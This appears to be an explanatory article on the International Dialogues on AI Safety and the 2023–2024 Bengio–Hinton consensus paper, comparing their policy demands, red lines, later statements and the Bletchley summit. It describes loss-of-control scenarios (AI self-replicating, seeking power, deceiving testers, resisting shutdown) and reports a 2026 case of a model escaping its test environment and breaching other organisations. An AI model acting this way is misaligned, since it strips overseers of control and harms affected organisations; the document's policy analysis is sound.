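# The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

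## What are the paper and the dialogues, and who stands behind both?

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is a short policy article that 25 researchers published in the journal *Science* in May 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements about the risks of artificial intelligence. Scientists held the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, released an early version of the article, and issued a statement from the meeting, all in the two weeks before the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Six people put their names to both texts. Both contain the unusual demand that AI companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

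### Two short texts

The article began as a preprint, a version that authors make public before a journal publishes it. In the preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called it a "short consensus paper". It has 24 authors and runs to seven pages, about half of them references. The peer-reviewed version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, came out in *Science* on 20 May 2024 and fills four pages. The journal published it as a Policy Forum (Scimex, *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*), its format for arguments about policy, and neither version reports an experiment.

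The Ditchley statement, which the organisers also call IDAIS-Oxford, is even shorter. It has under 500 words in English, with a Chinese text alongside. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, published both texts on 31 October 2023 in a press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The statement contains no references and little argument, so its weight depends almost entirely on who signed it.

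Both groups were mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues had in mind a few systems that companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers.

The worst danger in both texts is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues goals they did not intend. Bengio and colleagues write that a malicious person could build a harmful goal into a system on purpose, and that well-meaning developers could do so by accident, since nobody yet knows how to align AI behaviour reliably with complex values. A capable enough system might then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers, as computer worms do, which would make it very hard to shut down. People could also hand over control themselves. A company or army that pays people to check its AI's decisions is slower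 and more expensive than a rival that does not, so competition pushes companies and armies to check less and leave more decisions to AI.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" concedes that the AI systems of 2023 had only limited autonomy and bases its argument on where development was heading. At Ditchley, the signatories described the same concern as "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" and added that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades.

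### How the Ditchley meeting came about

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded and heads CHAI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

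FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation give different accounts of who organised the event. FAR AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, states in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* that it organised and facilitated the event, in partnership with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. The foundation, a British charity that runs private conferences in the house, wrote in *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* (2024) that it had convened the dialogue itself, notably with experts from the US and China, to prepare for the Bletchley summit. Both accounts can be true if "convened" means little more than hosting. FAR AI probably did most of the organising, since its description is more specific and the press address for the event was a FAR AI one.

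The stated purposes were to build a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI, inform talks between governments, and lay the groundwork for further cooperation against worst-case outcomes. FAR AI specified that these outcomes included human extinction, which CHAI's press release doesn't mention in its list of purposes.

The meeting took place from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), a notice from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. In its release of 31 October, CHAI wrote only that the meeting was "earlier this month", and some listings give 31 October, the day the statement came out. The scientists met at Ditchley. Some accounts place the meeting at Bletchley Park, confusing it with the government summit that opened there twelve days after the scientists left Ditchley.

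According to FAR AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR AI developed the first dialogue with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. Heide had studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The Forum began as a project that was legally and financially part of FAR AI. It started to separate in the second half of 2024 and was an independent non-profit by 1 May 2025, when FAR AI published *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. Later dialogues were held in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025). The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

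### What a track-two dialogue is for

IDAIS is a track-two dialogue, meaning talks between unofficial experts from different countries on matters their governments also negotiate. Participants may know ministers and advise them, but they speak for themselves. On the day of the Ditchley statement, Heide and two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a handbook for such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). They hoped the meetings might make influential people in AI better informed and more worried about safety, and might help lead to measures that need governments, such as a treaty or a global regulator.

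Guest and colleagues argue for publishing something after a dialogue because it can affect what each side expects of the other. If American developers assume that their Chinese rivals will skip costly safety measures, and Chinese developers assume the same about the Americans, each side has a reason to skip the measures too, even if both fear the result. A text that experts from both countries have signed gives each side some evidence that the other is also worried. The evidence is weak, since a professor's signature does not bind a company, and they advised organisers to make sure that participants understood the limits of one another's influence.

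The main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957 on. Guest and colleagues judged that such expert networks seemed to have helped cooperation on arms control. They also report that the conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attack. National loyalties also persisted among participants. In AI dialogues, according to the handbook, participants from Chinese institutions will on average have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, which may limit what they can say.

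The Ditchley meeting matched much of this advice. It included people from third countries, which makes an event look less like a contest between the US and China, and it ended with a public text. Guest and colleagues also suggested naming only some participants, so that people can still come if attending is politically awkward for them. The public record of Ditchley fits this suggestion, since more than 20 experts attended and, according to Tsinghua AIR, only some signed the text.

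The venue fits less well with the handbook, which recommends a fairly neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland. Ditchley belongs to a foundation whose stated aim is to renew democratic societies and their alliances. The Ditchley Foundation reports that in April 2023 it had worked with the US National Security Council on an event about controlling investment in Chinese technology. The Chinese conveners evidently attended anyway.

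The handbook should not count as independent support for IDAIS. Its recommendations come from historical analogies, literature on talks about violent conflict, and the writers' judgement. They say they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues, and one of the three writers was helping to run IDAIS.

### The two lists of names

CHAI listed 19 signatories of the Ditchley statement, and later lists include a twentieth, McGurk. The 19 overlap with the preprint's 24 authors as follows.

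| | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint and Ditchley statement | 6 | Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Dawn Song, Gillian Hadfield |
| Preprint only | 18 | Pieter Abbeel, Ashwin Acharya, Atılım Güneş Baydin, Jan Brauner, Jeff Clune, Anca Dragan, Qiqi Gao, Yuval Noah Harari, Geoffrey Hinton, Frank Hutter, Daniel Kahneman, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sheila McIlraith, Sören Mindermann, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Philip Torr, Xue Lan |
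| Ditchley statement only | 13 | Ed Felten, Roger Grosse, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Yang-Hui He, Sana Khareghani, Karine Perset, Elizabeth Seger, Max Tegmark, Yi Zeng, HongJiang Zhang, Xin Chen, Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide |

All four conveners of the dialogue therefore co-wrote the paper. The other two people on both lists are Song, a Berkeley specialist in AI security, and Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto. The *Science* version has a 25th author, the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell. It still lists Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, who died before it appeared.

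Hinton is the most famous name on the paper. He and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua (listed on the paper as Lan Xue), began signing IDAIS statements at the Beijing meeting in March 2024. Some people who attended the Ditchley meeting did not sign its statement, so a missing signature does not prove absence.

The paper's author list leans towards eminent people, including three Turing Award winners, a Nobel laureate and the best-selling historian Harari. The Ditchley signatories included people closer to policy, such as Khareghani, a former head of the UK Government Office for Artificial Intelligence, and Perset of the OECD. Two organisers, Heide and FAR AI's founder Gleave, also signed.

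In its press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford presented the *Science* version as the first agreement on policy priorities for advanced AI by so large and international a group. "International" needs some qualification, because although the preprint's 24 authors gave affiliations in North America, Britain, Germany, Israel and China, only four worked in China. Three of those four, Yao, Zhang and Xue, hold positions at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, as Tsinghua SPPM, the university's school of public policy, noted when it introduced its Chinese translation. The Ditchley statement also has four signatories from Chinese institutions, but they include people from outside Tsinghua, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI.

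Some of these people had ties to the industry they wanted governments to regulate. Bengio and colleagues disclosed in the *Science* version that Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and that Hadfield advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023.

Six people, including all four conveners, put their names to both texts, so the texts are not independent evidence of expert opinion. Treating them as the work of two separate groups that reached the same conclusion means counting some of the most influential people twice.

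### Who drafted what

Jan Brauner of the University of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, are the last two names on the paper and very probably led the writing and coordinated the other authors. The preprint has a footnote marking their "equal contribution", and the *Science* version adds that their order was random and lists both as contacts for correspondence. Equal contribution means only that neither did more than the other, but the University of Oxford also named these two, and none of the famous authors, as the contacts for interviews. The footnote does not show who wrote which passage or how much the others changed.

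There is less evidence about who drafted the Ditchley statement. CHAI wrote that "attendees produced a joint statement", and FAR AI used nearly the same words, but neither named a drafter. Heide was the press contact, which shows only that he handled publicity.

No published source documents that the two groups coordinated their drafting. CHAI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) announced the preprint on 24 October, and a week later CHAI published the Ditchley statement without mentioning the paper. IAPS was not a partner in the dialogue, but it had links to people behind each text. Acharya, an IAPS researcher, is an author of the paper, as IAPS's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* notes, and two other IAPS researchers wrote the handbook on dialogues together with Heide. The 95 references in the *Science* version include the declaration that governments agreed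 at the Bletchley summit and work from as late as April 2024, but neither of the two IDAIS statements that existed by then.

Some exchange between the two texts is still likely. The preprint cites a web page visited on 16 October 2023, so its authors were still working on it two days before the Ditchley meeting opened, and they released it four days after the meeting closed. The conveners must have known both texts. The one-third demand is also too specific to have arisen twice by chance among people who were talking to each other. Most likely the shared authors brought it to Ditchley from a nearly finished draft, but the dates also allow for it having entered the paper from the meeting.

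## What do the two texts demand, and how did the demands change later?

The paper and the Ditchley statement share most of their demands, but only the paper argues for them at length. The *Science* version makes the same case for alarm as the preprint and differs mainly in the remedies it proposes.

### From fast progress to loss of control

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* first argues that AI is advancing quickly. Spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, while AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind a leading model grew about tenfold a year. Technology companies had enough cash to pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones, and programmers and chip designers were already using AI to build better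 AI. Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level, and wrote that systems better than people in many critical domains might arrive in that decade or the next.

Companies were also trying to build autonomous AI that could pursue goals and act in the world. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, was not autonomous, but developers quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and operate other software.

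Autonomy is dangerous if developers cannot control which goals a system ends up with, and the paper gives two reasons why they can't. First, developers train a system with a reward signal that usually captures only part of what they want, so the system may learn to follow its instructions literally without doing what they intended. Second, the training data never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something else in a new situation. Bengio and colleagues doubted that these problems would go away by themselves as models grew.

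"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" then argues that humans could lose control of AI, because a capable system with the wrong goal resists correction and competition weakens human oversight. The worst outcome the paper names is human extinction.

The evidence is better for the early steps of the argument than for the late ones. The growth rates were measurable, and researchers had seen both kinds of training failure. The claim that an AI system would outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it was a forecast, and the main precedent offered for it is the computer worm, which spreads but does not plan. Bengio and colleagues answer doubts about the forecast by arguing that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, but they do not estimate how bad either would be.

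The Ditchley signatories made their case in one paragraph of the statement, which CHAI published. They began with misuse, warning that anyone could easily get around the safety filters of the time and that frontier AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They then raised loss of control, and added that even AI that does what its designers intend could destabilise or disempower institutions. Together, they believed, these dangers may amount to "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They did not explain how AI would escape human control, but the paper does.

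### The demands side by side

| Demand | Ditchley statement | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Mandatory for creating, selling or using models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives | Developers register key information on frontier systems and their data |
| Monitoring of computing | Governments monitor large data centres | Regulators monitor model development and supercomputer use |
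| Incident reports | Governments track AI incidents | Regulators make reporting mandatory |
| Outside audits | Independent audits of information security and model safety | *Science* version: auditors get deep access from the start of development |
| Burden of proof | Developers show regulators that a system will not cross red lines | *Science* version: developers make a safety case |
| Shutdown | Immediate termination of a system that crosses a red line, with all its copies | Governments are ready to halt development and deployment |
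| Licensing | Not mentioned by name | Governments are ready to license exceptionally capable systems |
| Liability | None | Developers and owners answer for harms they could have foreseen and prevented |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Mandatory |
| If-then commitments | None | Companies make them while regulation is incomplete |

Both texts add the one-third demand on safety spending.

The statement goes furthest in asking governments to cooperate on building the capacity to terminate every copy of a model. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer switch off those copies. Governments would have to know where the copies are to terminate them all, which is presumably one reason the signatories wanted copies registered too. The statement does not describe how a shutdown would work against someone who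 hides a copy. The paper makes no equivalent demand. It would also spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from heavy bureaucracy, a concern that the statement addresses only through its capability threshold.

The two texts are closer on licensing than the table suggests. The English statement says developers should satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross red lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. The Chinese text adds that they must do this to obtain the regulators' approval, and requiring approval before deployment is effectively licensing.

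Liability and whistleblower protection appear only in the paper. Its liability rule would cover harm that foreseeably results from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict, so a company could not defend itself by saying that it had not expected what its model did. Both measures depend on courts and employment law, which differ greatly between China and the West. That may be why a joint statement left them out, though this is a guess.

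In an if-then commitment, a company promises in advance to take specified safety measures if a named dangerous capability appears in one of its models. Bengio and colleagues meant these commitments to apply until regulation was complete. They wanted outsiders to scrutinise them and regulators to draw on the best ones when setting standards for everyone. The main weakness is that a company can rewrite its own commitment.

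### What the *Science* version added

The most important addition in May 2024 was the safety case, a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The developer identifies what could go wrong, describes the safeguards, shows that the system will not cross certain red lines, and makes claims specific enough to disprove. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already make such cases. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, have experts and outside auditors check the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false.

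Bengio and colleagues wanted this because they did not trust testing alone. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. The capability might appear in a slightly different setting or after someone improves the model. The model might also behave well only because it is being evaluated. They concluded that any decision that relies on a model staying below a red line needs a large safety margin.

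"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" asks for auditors to have more access to a model from the start of its development. They would work on site, inspect the model's internals and retrain it themselves. Retraining would let them find out what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The governance plans of the time mostly required companies to report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release.

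The revised paper also proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. The requirements would be strict if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. People who disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive could then support the same law, since those who expect slow progress would not expect the strict requirements to take effect. But the scheme needs tests that detect a milestone in time, and according to the paper, tests can miss it.

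If nobody knows how to align a very capable system and tests cannot rule out danger, no honest developer can complete a safety case for it. Requiring safety cases would then work as a ban until the science improves. The paper does not state this outright, but Bengio and colleagues come close when they write that "extreme governance measures" would be needed if safety remains too difficult. Stuart Russell had already accepted this consequence in October 2023, when he said in CHAI's press release that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

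### Red lines: Beijing, March 2024

At Ditchley the scientists had asked for red lines without naming any. Two months before the *Science* version came out, the second dialogue produced a list of five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication and improvement:** a system should be unable to copy itself, or to make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help.
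- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

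The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because regulators check them largely by testing, and the results are worthless if a system can fool its testers. Most of the lines concern what a system can do, so a model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack has crossed the line even if it never attacks anyone. The line on power seeking concerns behavior, and the word "unduly" leaves a lot open, since a company may deliberately give an AI agent money and access to do its work.

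Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended and signed the text, said he had found "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). A year later, the World Economic Forum (2025) referred to the Beijing list when explaining red lines that cover both harmful uses by people and harmful behaviour by AI itself.

The paper also lists self-replication, hacking and biological weapons among the capabilities that auditors should look for, along with large-scale persuasion, which is not on the Beijing list. The Beijing signatories went further than the paper. They held that no system should have the capabilities on their list, whereas in the paper a dangerous capability mostly triggers stricter safeguards. They also proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on whether its AI rules met a global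 standard, as judged by an international audit. They were milder than the Ditchley group on shutdown, asking for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" without repeating the demand to terminate every copy. These comparisons don't show who borrowed from whom, because several people helped write both texts.

### Safety assurance: Venice, September 2024

Participants in the third dialogue discussed enforcement of the Beijing red lines, according to FAR AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The dialogue produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which is the most detailed of the early statements and the closest to the *Science* paper.

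The centrepiece of the Venice statement is a "safety assurance framework" built on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Below the threshold, a developer does only limited testing. Above it, the developer must submit a safety case, and a state could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts approve the safety case. This resembles the paper's milestones, but the Venice signatories wanted a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe, which is more than the structured argument with testable claims that the paper requires. They also wrote that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist, so no developer of an advanced system could then have supplied the evidence they wanted.

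They also extended the checks past release. Software would keep verifying that a safety case's assumptions still held, and would safely shut down a model used in conditions the case did not cover. Engineers would owe the public a personal duty like that of doctors.

Two of the Venice proposals concern relations between states, which the paper covers only briefly. An international body would bring national AI safety authorities together to agree on registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. Researchers would also develop ways for states to verify what developers, and eventually other states, claim about their AI, for example with mechanisms built into AI chips. Without verification, a government that restrains its own companies cannot confirm that a rival is doing the same.

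### Deception: Shanghai, July 2025

IDAIS quotes the central claim of the fourth dialogue's statement, that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Fourteen months earlier, the *Science* paper had described AI exploiting weaknesses in shutdown mechanisms as something researchers knew only from theory or laboratory experiments.

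The demands changed less. The signatories wanted developers to test their models for safety before release and monitor them afterwards. They also wanted red lines that others can verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and more work on AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI judged in its *Special Edition* (2025) that much of the text echoed earlier statements and that the urgency was new. Concordia is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, so it is not a neutral observer.

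The wording of the red lines changed, however. Most of the Beijing lines concerned what AI is able to do, while IDAIS describes the later Shanghai lines as actions that AI must never take. Models were becoming more capable every few months, which may make a ban on dangerous abilities harder to maintain than a ban on dangerous actions. But a ban on actions offers less protection, because it permits a system that could do great harm as long as it doesn't do so.

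### London, April 2026

IDAIS has met once since Shanghai, for its fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four original conveners among the participants. The declaration's full text, in Chinese and English, is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

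Misuse, the opening point at Ditchley, is almost the whole subject here. The signatories expected that within a year, people outside government with very little capacity of their own would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They judged that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, and that biological misuse was following more slowly. Loss of control comes up only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

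The text proposes that governments and developers agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and that they set these levels in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary commitments. Defenders would get early access to new models so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Developers would check the identities of users seeking the most dangerous capabilities. The text does not mention red lines or safety cases by name.

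The London signatories also took a different view of open models from the Ditchley group. They called the release of a frontier model's weights, the files needed to run it, irreversible. They therefore focused on delaying release and on research into removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data. They admitted that such filtering would only slow the spread, but it is still a more realistic plan than terminating every copy after the weights have been downloaded.

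### The open letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. The letter is not an IDAIS statement, and many of its signatories are computer security researchers. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Hinton and Bengio, also signed.

The immediate cause was a series of break-ins by AI. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in the summer and breached the systems of several organizations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Other companies then disclosed similar cases. In September, several leading companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, but it had no formal means of enforcement, according to Reuters's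 *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

The signatories ask for three things:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI capable of hacking should contain it securely at once, and should start by disconnecting it from the internet.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safe ways of giving such models more access, and to keep a record of containment failures.
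- Organisations must report every security incident in which containment fails, and the reports should eventually become public.

The body proposed in the letter would write best practices and collect reports. The letter mentions no power to license a model, fine a company or order a shutdown. Press headlines described the body as a regulator or an enforcer of standards, but the letter does not explicitly give it either role.

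The letter's demands are much narrower than what scientists wanted in 2023. It contains no red lines, liability rules or spending target, and does not mention extinction. The signatories accept that the incidents can be seen either as evidence that alignment matters or as the result of careless security and preventable with stronger barriers, and they ask for work on both alignment and security. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, holds the second view and did not sign, Reuters reported.

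The letter is more demanding than the 2023 texts on two points, though. It calls for disconnecting a model from the internet, which a laboratory can do the same day, without waiting for a regulator to define a threshold. The 2026 signatories also want incident reports to show the risks to the public as well as governments, whereas in 2023 both groups wanted the reports mainly for governments.

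## How did the two texts reinforce each other before the Bletchley summit?

The preprint and the Ditchley statement came out a week apart in October 2023 and received separate news coverage, so their shared demands got more attention than either text would have brought them alone. The two texts probably had little effect on what governments agreed at Bletchley, because British officials had drafted much of the agreement before either was public.

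### From Ditchley to Bletchley

When the scientists met at Ditchley on 18 October, the UK government already had a draft of the summit's closing declaration, dated two days earlier. Also on 18 October, Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing. In it, the Chinese government called on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*.

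The preprint came out on Tuesday 24 October. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the British announcements that followed. Officials published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI on 25 October, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI the next day. On 27 October seven leading developers published their safety policies. On 30 October President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also covered discrimination and jobs. Such an order takes longer than six days to write, so the preprint can hardly have shaped it.

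The Ditchley statement appeared on 31 October, the day before the summit began. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. On 2 November, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing new AI models, and Sunak announced that Bengio would chair an international report on the state of AI science.

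### Different headlines

Press coverage of the preprint focused on funding and legal liability. Reuters, in a report that Insurance Journal carried, opened with the one-third demand and then turned to AI companies' liability. The Guardian led with liability. The trade site VentureBeat opened with Bengio and Hinton, "two of the so-called AI godfathers", and listed the one-third demand first among the proposals. VentureBeat called the proposals significant because they came just before the summit, so the timing of the release evidently helped.

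The Financial Times opened its story on the Ditchley statement with the Chinese academics who were attending the summit and had signed a warning of "existential risk to humanity". It said the proposals focused more on existential risk than Biden's order or the European Union's planned AI Act did.

Some of this coverage was inexact. Reuters placed the summit in London. The Financial Times wrote that the scientists wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety, when the statement's figure was one third, and that they called for an international regulatory body. The last error is more serious, because a regulatory body could give orders to companies or states. The Ditchley signatories had instead asked for "an international coordination process" in the statement, which CHAI published, and regular meetings between officials would satisfy that.

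### How one text could help the other

When two texts make the same demand within a week, it can look like experts have agreed on it independently. These two texts were not independent, but Concordia AI covered them in the same issue of its newsletter and presented them together as evidence of agreement on frontier risks and policy. It called a fixed percentage for safety "a powerful proposal" and expected the standing of the Chinese conveners to add to the proposal's appeal in China. The repetition therefore impressed at least one informed reader, but it did not persuade governments to put any figure into the summit's documents.

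The texts complemented each other better in the kinds of authority they had. The preprint had the more famous names. Four of its authors worked in China, but Reuters mentioned only Yao, in a list of names near the end, and VentureBeat mentioned none of the four. A week later, a major newspaper mentioned the Chinese scientists in the opening line of its report on the Ditchley statement. Readers who followed both stories would have learned that some of the best-known people in AI wanted binding rules and that prominent Chinese scientists did too. Most of that was already true of the preprint alone, but the press had not reported it that way.

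Signatories could also raise the demands at the summit in person. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names only organisations, but they include the employers of several Ditchley signatories, among them Mila, Berkeley, the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bengio certainly attended, since Mila later quoted him as encouraged by how seriously governments and companies had taken the issue "throughout the AI Safety Summit".

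It is harder to tell whether the Chinese signatories attended. Three of the four signatories from Chinese institutions worked at Tsinghua or the Beijing Academy of AI, and neither is on the list. Only the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which employed Yi Zeng, is on it. Concordia AI, which attended, also mentions the Chinese Academy of Sciences but not Tsinghua. The other three may have come with the government delegation, but the public record does not confirm the Financial Times's mention of "several Chinese academic attendees".

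### The summit's results against the demands

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) sets out the governments' position. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) contains the agreement on testing, and the chair's summary records what participants discussed but did not agree on.

| Demand | Outcome at Bletchley |
|---|---|
| Recognise the danger of losing control | Declaration accepts that "catastrophic" harm is possible, deliberate or not; no mention of extinction |
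| International coordination | Further summits, a research network and a joint scientific report |
| Outside audits and tests | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies back external testing before and after release, without legal force |
| Developers prove safety before release | Suggested by participants, left for later summits |
| Binding rules | Suggested by participants, left for later summits |
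| Immediate shutdown | Some discussion of an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure |
| Registration of open-source copies | Debate about open models in general, no agreement |
| Other registration, monitoring of computing, incident reports | Nothing |
| Liability and whistleblower protection | Nothing |
| One third of research budgets on safety | Governments plan to invest in safety research, with no amount |

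The Ditchley statement and the declaration match most closely on research. The Ditchley signatories wanted a global network of institutions for AI safety research and governance. In the declaration, governments promised to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, but did not include governance in that promise. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test models, and the US announced its own institute.

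Participants raised several of the stronger demands at the summit. According to the chair's summary, someone suggested treating models as dangerous until proven safe, at least above certain capability thresholds, which is very close to what Bengio and Russell had called for in the Ditchley press release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. The UK government did not name the speakers, so it is unclear whether they were signatories. It listed these ideas under "more ambitious policies" for participants to revisit at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

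The summit was never likely to produce binding rules. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported for the Associated Press that such rules were not among the summit's goals, and that Sunak wanted to understand AI fully before regulating it. The scientists had asked for laws, but the summit produced a voluntary agreement among companies and governments that were already willing to join.

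China was not part of that agreement. Kinnard reported that China did not attend the second day, and other accounts have repeated this, but the Chinese science ministry contradicted it on 3 November. The ministry said that Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, according to *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, a Reuters story in the Indonesian newspaper Kontan. Britain had not listed him, and he was missing from the group photograph. The ministry declined to say why China had not backed the testing plan. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries".

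This was a poor result for the dialogue's purposes. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were on the list of attendees, but neither joined the testing agreement. That agreement was the only commitment at Bletchley that applied to actual models, but it covered only Western companies and gave neither side any assurance about how the other would test its AI.

### Did the texts influence the summit?

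A leaked draft of the summit declaration is the best evidence against the idea that the two texts shaped its wording. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, described the draft of 16 October for Bloomberg. It already warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm", which became "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the final version. It also contained the lines about evaluation metrics, safety testing tools and public research, almost word for word. Officials meant to settle the text by 25 October, a day after the preprint appeared and six days before the Ditchley statement.

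The scientists could still have influenced officials privately in those last days, since they had met at Ditchley and some of them knew the British government well. But the declaration became weaker on the point that mattered most to them. In the draft, officials warned that "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", while in the final version governments wrote only of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Private lobbying may have prevented an even weaker declaration, but there is no evidence that it did.

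An earlier text is more likely to have influenced Sunak. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Zeng were among the signatories. At Bletchley, Sunak said there was a case for believing that AI posed "a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war". If members of the group changed his mind, they probably did so months before they went to Ditchley.

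Bengio's appointment is the main evidence on the other side. He had just signed both warnings, and he was now to chair a report telling governments what scientists knew about frontier AI and its risks. That report became the International AI Safety Report. Zeng joined its expert advisory panel and Ya-Qin Zhang became a senior adviser, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

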